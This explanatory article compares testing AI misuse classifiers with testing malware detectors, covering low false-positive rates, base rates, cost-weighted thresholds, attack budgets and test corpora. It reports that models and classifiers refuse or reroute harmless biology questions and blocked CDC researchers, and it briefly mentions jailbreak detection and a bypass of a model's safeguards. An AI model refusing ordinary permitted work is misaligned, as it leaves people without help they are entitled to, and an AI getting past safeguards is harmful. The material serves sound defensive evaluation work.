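# Testing AI misuse classifiers the way malware detectors are tested: low false-positive rates and attackers with bounded budgets

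## Background: malware detectors, misuse classifiers and the testing practice in question

A malware detector is a program that decides whether a computer file is malicious. A misuse classifier is a model that reads requests to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and flags those that would help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Both process mostly harmless material and face people trying to evade them. Researchers have worked on machine-learning malware detectors since the mid-1990s and have developed a demanding way to test them. They measure how much malware a detector catches when it is allowed almost no false alarms, and how that changes as an attacker's budget grows, using as much data as a security company sees. AI developers also need tests for their misuse classifiers, and this method is an obvious candidate,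 though whether it fits depends on the details of both kinds of system.

### What each one reads, and what a flag sets off

Many malware detectors use static analysis, which means they judge a file without running it. Software first converts the file into a list of numbers, called features, that record properties such as the file's header, the functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, by Doan, Yang and colleagues, uses 2,381 features per file. A model then combines the features into one score. An IBM detector from the 1990s used a simple version of this method. According to *The Hot Zone*, an account of IBM's virus research, a neural network set the number of demerits for each suspect triplet of code in a disk's boot sector, the part that a computer reads on starting up. Code with enough demerits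 was quarantined so that it could no longer run. If the code was harmless, the company might still search its whole network for an infection that did not exist.

Anthropic runs a set of misuse classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that fire when a user asks for something in a safeguarded area or when the model starts to produce harmful output. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer begins or midway through it. By default, a less capable Claude model then answers instead. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses.

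Some misuse classifiers monitor conversations without blocking them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. Claude identifies the kind of harm, if any, writes a one-sentence explanation, and assigns a priority score for human review.

A malware detector normally gives one verdict per file, whereas studies of AI traffic use different units, which might be a request, an exchange, a conversation or a session. This difference matters for every rate quoted later. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared with a false-positive rate per request, because it counts correct and mistaken triggers together and a session with fifty requests has fifty chances of a false alarm.

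### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Both kinds of system usually flag an input *x* when its score *s(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. A false positive is a harmless input that the system flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful.

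Suppose a detector processes 1,000,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 harmful ones, a base rate of about 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Setting | Harmful inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 1,000,000) | Detection rate | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 900 | 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 99.0% |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 100 | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
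| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Raising the threshold increases accuracy, even though the detector then misses 900 harmful inputs instead of 100. A detector that never flags anything has exactly the same accuracy as the one with the higher threshold, because harmless inputs are so numerous that accuracy depends almost entirely on them. Accuracy also doesn't show that the lower threshold produces 10,000 false flags alongside its 900 correct ones.

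Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a score that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which in its own tests cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about their lab results or symptoms should notice the change. But raising the threshold would also reduce the number of flags, so showing that the classifier improved requires the detection rates before and after the change.

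### The whole curve and one point on it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, with strict thresholds at the left end and lax ones at the right. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

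Very little of the area under the ROC curve lies at FPRs where anyone would want to run a malware detector. The FPRs between 0 and 0.1% take up one thousandth of the horizontal axis. A detector that caught nothing at those FPRs and everything at higher ones would have an AUC of 0.999, but it would be useless to a company that could tolerate an FPR of only 0.05%. A few harmless inputs with very high scores are enough to cause this. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) notes that, in detecting attacks on a surgical robot, the AUC can stay high despite such inputs, but these inputs determine the threshold once someone specifies a target FPR.

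The effect is large in real malware data. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, compared two detectors on test files from the security company Sophos, about 1.4 million malicious and 2.8 million harmless. One combined five models built from decision trees (with a program called LightGBM), the other five neural networks. Their AUCs were 0.984 and 0.998, which looks like a choice between very good and slightly better. The researchers then chose thresholds on separate data to give a target FPR, and applied them to the test files. (The rate that a threshold gives on new data is the realised FPR, and it need not equal the target.)

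| Target FPR | Detection rate, decision trees | Detection rate, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.6% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 23.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 9.9% | 80.2% |

At the strictest setting, one detector catches eight times as much malware as the other. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks files, and Nguyen and colleagues accept it for parts of malware analysis where the task is to rank files. They object to its use for antivirus, where the detector has to operate at one particular point on the curve.

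The same gap appears in detectors for AI traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look inside a model's computation for signs of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to produce what its safety training would make it refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an average AUC of 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreaks, but at a target FPR of 1% it caught on average only 17.4% of the prompts in a family. None of the internal detectors got above 41.6% on any of the four models in the study.

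Detection can rise abruptly with a small increase in the false-positive rate (FPR). On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family's 500 prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The detector goes from nearly useless to perfect against that family within about two percentage points of false alarms, and its AUC of 0.942 does not reflect this. The four models are small by current standards, and a detection in this study means recognising an attack prompt, not preventing a harmful answer, so the figures do not carry over to large commercial systems, although the arithmetic behind the gap does.

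### Attackers and their budgets

Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits jailbreak prompts that others have published, without taking the detector into account. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs based on how the detector works or responds. Because an adaptive attacker can also use the published prompts, the detection rate against the best adaptive attack can only be the same or lower.

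How far an attack lowers the detection rate depends on what the attacker may do, so a tester has to set a limit, called the attack budget. For a malware detector, the tester might take a harmless dummy program that the detector has learned to flag, let the attacker alter 10 of its 2,381 features, then 50, then 200, and record how often the detector still flags it. For a misuse classifier, the tester might declare cake recipes forbidden and give the attacker ten attempts to get one out of the system, then a hundred, then a thousand. Plotting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate against the budget gives a budget curve. Some tests instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that get through.

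Of these two examples, the cap on altered features limits how far an input may move from the original, while the cap on attempts limits the attacker's effort. Tests of AI safeguards tend to measure effort. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts for one such test. The attacker's goal can also differ. A malware attacker may need only one file that passes as harmless. Developers of AI systems worry most about a universal jailbreak, one method of prompting that gets harmful answers to most questions in a domain. A single harmful answer that gets past a classifier does not by itself amount to a universal jailbreak.

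### Three rules and two questions

The malware practice comes down to three rules:

1. Judge a detector by its detection rate at a very low FPR.
2. Raise the attack budget step by step, and report the detection rate at each step.
3. Use data at production scale, that is, about as many and as varied inputs as a deployed detector meets.

A study can address any one of these three concerns and ignore the others. Nguyen and colleagues used strict false-positive rates and millions of files but included no attacker, while Doan and colleagues addressed all three concerns in a study of 20 million files.

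The rule about low false-positive rates is the oldest. Nguyen and colleagues trace the concern to the first machine-learning research on malware, *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1995), which was done at IBM when more than three new viruses appeared each day. IBM later shipped a neural network to millions of PC users. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* describes the difficulties of turning it into a product, including balancing false positives and false negatives to meet users' expectations. By one count, the detector had raised three false positives, all on security programs whose code resembled viruses, and had found about half a dozen previously unknown boot viruses. Nguyen and colleagues say a product's false-positive rate should be at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less, but they found no agreed limit in the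 literature.

Production-scale data matters partly because low rates are hard to measure. At an FPR of 0.001%, a test with 100,000 harmless files would produce one false positive on average, and a second would double the measured rate. Even in the Sophos data, the realised FPRs at the strictest setting correspond to only 11 wrongly flagged files for one detector and 12 for the other.

AI security research already uses parts of this practice. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures jailbreak detection at FPRs such as 0.1%, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that, at an FPR of 1%, their monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an FPR of 0.1% to test detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for an AI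 application to process. At that rate, its own detector caught 65.3% of these attacks, and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

Some papers have adopted one of the three rules, but that does not mean all three should govern how developers test misuse classifiers. It remains open whether the rules should decide how a developer evaluates a single classifier, and whether they should decide which of two classifiers is better. An evaluation has to measure how well the classifier will handle the traffic and attackers it will meet. A comparison can be less realistic if both classifiers face the same conditions, but fair conditions are hard to arrange. Jacob and colleagues, for instance, trained their detector on one part of their benchmark and tested it on another, which gave it a familiarity with the material that PromptGuard did not have.

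Even under identical conditions, which detector catches more may depend on the FPR. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At a target FPR of 5%, MTK caught 74.2% on average over the twelve families and the probe caught 68.3%, but at 1% the probe caught 41.6% and MTK caught 17.4%.

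## Choosing how many false positives to allow

When the ranking of two detectors depends on the false-positive rate, we have to choose a rate before we can say which is better. Developers also have to choose a rate when they deploy a classifier. The right rate depends on how rare harmful inputs are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Arguments for very low rates are often based only on rarity, which can mislead when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

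### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an AI system receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests at an FPR of 0.1% flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. With a stricter threshold, the classifier might detect 60% at an FPR of 0.001%. It would then flag 60 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so about 3 flags in 8 would be correct.

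Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Writing π for the base rate:

precision = π · detection rate / (π · detection rate + (1 − π) · FPR)

When the base rate of misuse, π, is tiny, false positives far outnumber correct flags unless the false-positive rate (FPR) is tiny too. Raising detection from 60% to 100% increases correct flags by only two thirds, whereas cutting the FPR from 0.1% to 0.001% removes 99% of the false ones.

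*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to programs that search a computer's activity records for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

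Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users that produces a million activity records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that never misses has a precision of 66%, and one that catches only 70% of intrusions has 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, even the perfect detector's precision drops to about 2%. The security officer would see roughly a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones.

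Axelsson knew of no experiments on whether security officers keep checking intrusion alarms when many are false, and so drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies indicated that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Axelsson therefore recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events. An FPR of 0.1% can sound strict even when it means 10,000 false alarms for 90 hits.

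This argument depends on a person investigating the alarms and getting tired of them. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, its false alarms interrupt users instead. Precision alone can't determine whether interrupting 10,000 users is too much for stopping 90 requests, because that depends on how harmful the interruptions and the stopped requests would be.

### Why malware detectors have such strict limits

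Nguyen and colleagues put the limit on a malware product's false-positive rate at 0.1%, and preferably 0.001%. They report that most published studies use rates between 0.1% and 0.00002%, a five-thousandfold range. One of their reasons for low rates is that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. That ratio comes from *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, by Li, Roundy and colleagues, which covers only files that appear on a single computer. Such files made up 94% of the program files in their data from 100 million machines. Their classifier caught 92% of the malicious ones at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. At 80 to 1, those rates mean 112 false alarms for every 92 malicious files caught.

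But malware isn't very rare at 80 harmless files to 1 malicious one, and that ratio can't by itself justify a limit of 0.001%. Given 80,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, a detector with 90% detection at an FPR of 0.1% would catch 900 malicious files and raise 80 false alarms. Its precision would be 92%, which would satisfy Axelsson's security officer. The reasons for a limit a hundred times lower must be the enormous number of files that a product scans and the damage that one mistake can do. If a detector quarantines a file that the operating system needs, the computer may stop working. Nguyen and colleagues also point to the hours that analysts and support staff spend on non-threats, and to everyone else's interrupted work.

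*Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes a deployed product that detected malicious macros, which are small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. The detector repeatedly flagged the same 58 harmless documents across several versions of its model. Most of them came from two commercial financial tools that many businesses depend on, and customers considered the files critical to their operations.

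The researchers cut false alarms by a factor of 23 on average by adjusting the model separately for each customer's environment. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the 58 documents had scores ranging from near 0% to near 100%, and clearing them all would have meant letting almost every file through. Putting the documents on a list of approved files didn't work well either, because such lists identify a file by a fingerprint that changes whenever someone edits it.

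The problem would barely have changed the FPR, because 58 more false alarms among the study's about 650,000 harmless documents would raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points. The FPR is an average over everyone's files, but these mistakes repeatedly affected a few businesses. A misuse classifier's false positives can likewise repeatedly affect people in a few professions.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

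Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that a request *x* has probability *p* of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* · C_FN. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · C_FP. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > C_FP / C_FN

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before anyone looks at the request, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio *L(x)*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a request like *x* is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Substituting gives the cost rule:

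flag when *L(x)* > (1 − π) · C_FP / (π · C_FN)

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, (1 − π) / π is almost exactly 100,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a request is worthwhile only when its likelihood ratio is above about 1,000. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1, so the system should flag any request even slightly more typical of misuse than of ordinary use.

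The example of 10 million requests shows how the choice of threshold affects total harm, counted here in units of one false alarm. The lower threshold leaves 10 misses and about 10,000 false alarms, while the higher one leaves 40 misses and about 100 false alarms.

| Cost of one miss | Likelihood ratio needed to flag | Total cost, lower threshold | Total cost, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
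| 100 | about 1,000 | 11,000 | 4,100 |
| 330 | about 300 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 100,000 | about 1 | 1,010,000 | 4,000,100 |

In the middle row, where each miss counts as 330 false alarms, the two thresholds break even: 10 misses plus 10,000 false alarms come to 13,300, and so do 40 misses plus 100 false alarms. The lower threshold catches 30 more harmful requests but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 330 times as bad as a false alarm. The better threshold changes from row to row even though the base rate stays the same, so the case for a low FPR depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm as well as on the base rate.

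Since 1 − π is practically 1, the rule depends on π · C_FN, the expected harm from misuse per request. Very rare misuse can therefore justify many false alarms if it is harmful enough. The rule is equivalent to flagging a request when its probability of misuse, *p*, exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). This threshold is about 1% in the top row and 0.001% in the bottom one, so a developer who fears a catastrophe should flag even requests that are almost certainly harmless.

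Anthropic reasons in this way, though it has not published numbers for the harm from classifier errors. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends the safety margin in the company's cybersecurity classifiers as a way to miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic also launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

The rule is hard to apply. A classifier's score is usually not a likelihood ratio, so a developer can't simply set the threshold to 1,000. The false-alarm counts are also right only if the threshold produces the FPR it was chosen for. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that thresholds that flagged 1% of one set of ordinary chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

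Some misses also do more harm than others. If the AI model would have refused a harmful request anyway, missing it does little damage and catching it adds little protection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. A detection rate that counts those catches overstates the harm prevented.

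### How rare misuse is

Public evidence on the base rate of catastrophic misuse is scarce. The closest thing to a measurement comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers, by mistake, did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people with access to those platforms generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human turn for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system's safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

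Even if all 62 transcripts had been misuse, the rate would be about one per two million exchanges. At that rate, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging a transcript would require a likelihood ratio of about 20,000. But the rate may not hold for the general public, because the exchanges came from contractors at work, and the search could have missed misuse that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise. Test traffic can also easily distort such an estimate. Here, counting every flagged transcript would have made it 19 times as high.

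Less severe harms are far more common. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a base rate of 0.88% for harassment, computed from production traffic. At that rate, a classifier with 90% detection and an FPR of 0.1% would have a precision of about 89%, compared with less than 1% in the example where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. It would therefore make little sense to set the same FPR limit for every category of misuse.

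Other published figures are counts with no total to divide them by. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but these bans cover every kind of violation. A later report from Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that five of them concern biology. These five cases show little more than that the base rate is above zero, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

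Because the base rate of misuse is so uncertain, a developer would do better to calculate the best threshold for several base rates than for just one. If the threshold barely changes between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If it changes a lot, the choice depends on a guess about the base rate, and the developer should say so.

### What a false alarm costs the user

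A casual user usually loses little from a false positive. In the days after Fable 5's launch, Silicon Canals reported that the biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to a weaker model. Gizmodo compared some of the questions that set off the safeguards to a third-grader's homework. The weaker model can give a schoolchild a good explanation of mitochondria, so each mistake does little harm, although there may be a great many of them.

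The same classifier can make the model useless to a biologist. Even after the August update, Fable 5 handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the most serious reported case, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Delays during an outbreak could harm people who have never used the model, so C_FP sometimes includes more than inconvenience to users.

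AI models also refuse harmless biology requests without any separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they refused.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a refusal, which measures how strongly a refusal indicates a toxin. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins and far fewer harmless sequences. Yet if only 1 in 100,000 sequences were toxins, even a ratio of 11.5 would put the odds that a refused sequence is a toxin at about 1 in 8,700. Refusing would do more harm than good unless a miss were thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

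Security researchers have a similar problem, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, which suggests that the miss did little harm. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The miss had left the company without access to its own product for weeks. The harms a developer weighs can differ a good deal from the harms to society.

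False alarms also drive away an AI developer's customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the interventions are a major complaint among developers, and quotes a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. In September, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a policy change that allows the model to search for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits.

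What counts as a false positive also depends on the policy's scope. Anthropic uses the term for cases in which a classifier flags content outside the scope of its rules. Virology is within that scope, so sending a virologist's legitimate question to a weaker model doesn't count as a false positive. A classifier could meet an FPR limit of 0.001% and still turn away every virologist. To account for this, a developer would also have to measure how often the classifier stops legitimate work that the policy covers.

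### Cheaper responses to a flag

The cost rule as described so far applies when flagged requests are refused. For any other response, C_FP becomes the burden that response places on a harmless user, and C_FN becomes the harm it prevents. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic called rerouting to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Suppose that rerouting burdens a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal and prevents nearly all the harm. The likelihood ratio needed to flag then falls from 1,000 to 100 in the earlier example, and the developer can justify a higher FPR.

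The gap in ability between the two models determines both how much a false positive harms a legitimate user and how much rerouting hinders an attacker. If the weaker model answers a question nearly as well, both effects are small, and they grow together as the gap widens. Rerouting works best for questions like the one about mitochondria, where a mistaken flag hardly matters. It helps the professional biologist least, because she wants the same capability that the developer is trying to withhold.

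Rerouting also has side effects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Users also need to know when rerouting happens. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew a policy that covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, after a backlash that began within hours of the release. When the response to a flag is hidden, users can't tell which answers to trust, and false positives may seem harmless because nobody complains about individual flags.

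Human review doesn't interrupt the user, but it takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy. Axelsson's argument applies in full here. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, the 10,000 false alarms in the first example take more than 800 hours a day, and the 100 false alarms at the stricter threshold take a little over 8. The size of the review team can therefore set the FPR limit before anyone estimates the harm from a miss. A review that happens after the answer has gone out can't take that answer back, but it can lead to a ban before the user gets the next one.

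A developer can also combine responses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For malware, Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending files the detector is uncertain about to a slower program or a human analyst. A misuse classifier could likewise have a low threshold for review, a higher one for rerouting and the highest for refusal, each with its own FPR limit.

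When legitimate users and attackers write the same words, the likelihood ratio of the text is close to 1, so no threshold can separate them, however good the classifier is. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a request for help with a grant application for chikungunya research of a kind that can make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's biological classifier flagged it, and the company stressed that vaccine research can look a lot like work on a weapon. Information about who is asking can still separate the two groups. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give vetted security and life-science professionals more permissive safeguards, and the cost rule supports this. If misuse among vetted users is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio needed to flag them is a hundred times higher, and it is higher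 still because a false alarm does them more harm.

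## Collecting harmless and harmful test data

A developer needs a collection of harmless inputs to check that a detector meets the chosen false-positive rate, and a collection of harmful inputs to measure its detection rate. The measured rates predict how the detector will perform in use only if the collections resemble the inputs it will receive there. Malware researchers have spent years building shared collections and learning how testing on them can give misleading results.

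### Three public malware corpora

For a long time most researchers tested malware detectors on private files, so nobody could compare their results. Copyright law often prevents people from redistributing harmless programs, and deciding whether a file is malicious takes an expert's time. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) avoided the copyright problem by publishing each file's features and its hash, a fingerprint that identifies the file, instead of the file itself. They labelled the files using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. They acknowledged that this made EMBER relatively easy, since files that so many products recognise are not difficult to detect.

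That first edition covered files from 2017 or earlier. Many later papers use EMBER2018 instead. Elastic, which maintains the data, says the dataset's creators chose the 2018 files to be harder for machine-learning models to classify.

*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a much larger corpus from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. Its labels combine Sophos's internal sources with outside ones. The companies also released almost 10 million of the malicious files themselves, after changing two fields in each so it would not run. They held back the harmless files because of intellectual property concerns.

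*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the three corpora, contains the same number of files from each of 64 weeks, in six formats that include Android apps and PDFs. The researchers labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a new VirusTotal scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled a file malicious only if it was flagged by at least five products whose makers had no known connection, and they discarded everything in between. They published code for downloading the original files from VirusTotal, and CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* describes a supplement with the raw code of 16.3 million functions from malicious files.

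| Corpus | Files | Period | Harmless test files | Malicious test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 | 1 million | 2018 or earlier | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| SOREL-20M | 19.7 million | January 2017 to April 2019 | 2,834,441 | 1,360,622 |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million | September 2023 to December 2024 | 303,000 | 303,000 |

### What "production scale" means

Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) calls its corpus "production-scale", which is roughly right as a description of its size. Harang and Rudd found that 3 to 4 million files were enough to rank models reliably and to examine low false-positive rates, whereas EMBER's test set was too small for rates of 0.1% or below. But they estimate that commercial detectors are trained on tens to hundreds of millions of files.

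The mix of files is less realistic. SOREL-20M's test set has about two harmless files for each malicious one, while Nguyen and colleagues give a ratio of 80 to 1 on a network. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) also found that SOREL-20M has about four programs for every library file, and that barely 10% of the libraries are malicious. A detector could therefore do well partly by learning that libraries are usually harmless, which would not help a customer whose malware arrives as a library.

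The files were also old. When Sophos released the corpus in December 2020, its newest file was 20 months old, and the company expected antivirus vendors to already recognise the vast majority of the malware. Researchers keep using such corpora for years. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses EMBER's 2018 files in its experiments.

Joyce and colleagues tried to make up for easy files with a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 products flagged at first. They scored their baseline detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.572 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of this drop occurred because malware made up half of the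 ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge mix, and precision falls when malware is rarer. But the challenge files must also be much harder to detect, because the detector scored 0.899 on another mix in which under 1% of files were malicious, all from malware families that had appeared since its training.

### Newer test files and a realistic share of malware

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a tester randomly splits files into training and test sets, most families end up in both, and the detector only has to recognise relatives of files it has already processed. Once deployed, it will face families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

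In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and retested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Division of the apps | Malware in training | Malware in testing | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
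|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 10% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 90% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 90% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Putting the apps in time order reduced DREBIN's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. The last two rows use the same trained detectors and malware, and differ only in the number of harmless apps in the test. Fewer harmless apps mean fewer false positives, so precision and the F1 score rise.

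Pendlebury and colleagues propose three constraints on any such test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from that same period.
3. Malware's share of the test files must match its share in actual use.

If the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malicious apps predate a certain Android function, using that function becomes a sign of harmlessness.

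The researchers also condense a detector's decline into one number, the area under time (AUT). With *f*(*k*) as the score in month *k* and *N* as the number of months,

AUT = 1 / (*N* − 1) · Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid had the best result in the original papers, an F1 score of up to 0.99, but that came from a test with 86% malware. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and then fell behind, so the better choice depends on how often the owner can retrain. Retraining needs new labels, but labelling just 1% of the new apps each month, 709 in all, raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82.

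The constraint on malware's share matters less when a tester reports the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Neither rate depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless files, and the tester can calculate precision afterwards for any base rate. EMBER2024, which is half malware by design, is therefore suitable for measuring detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it overstates precision. The tester cannot make a similar correction for a test set that overlaps in time with the training set.

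Detectors decline at different rates in different fields. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found less change over time in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. They also warned against treating 10% as a universal share of malware, since estimates for Android alone range from 6% to about 16%.

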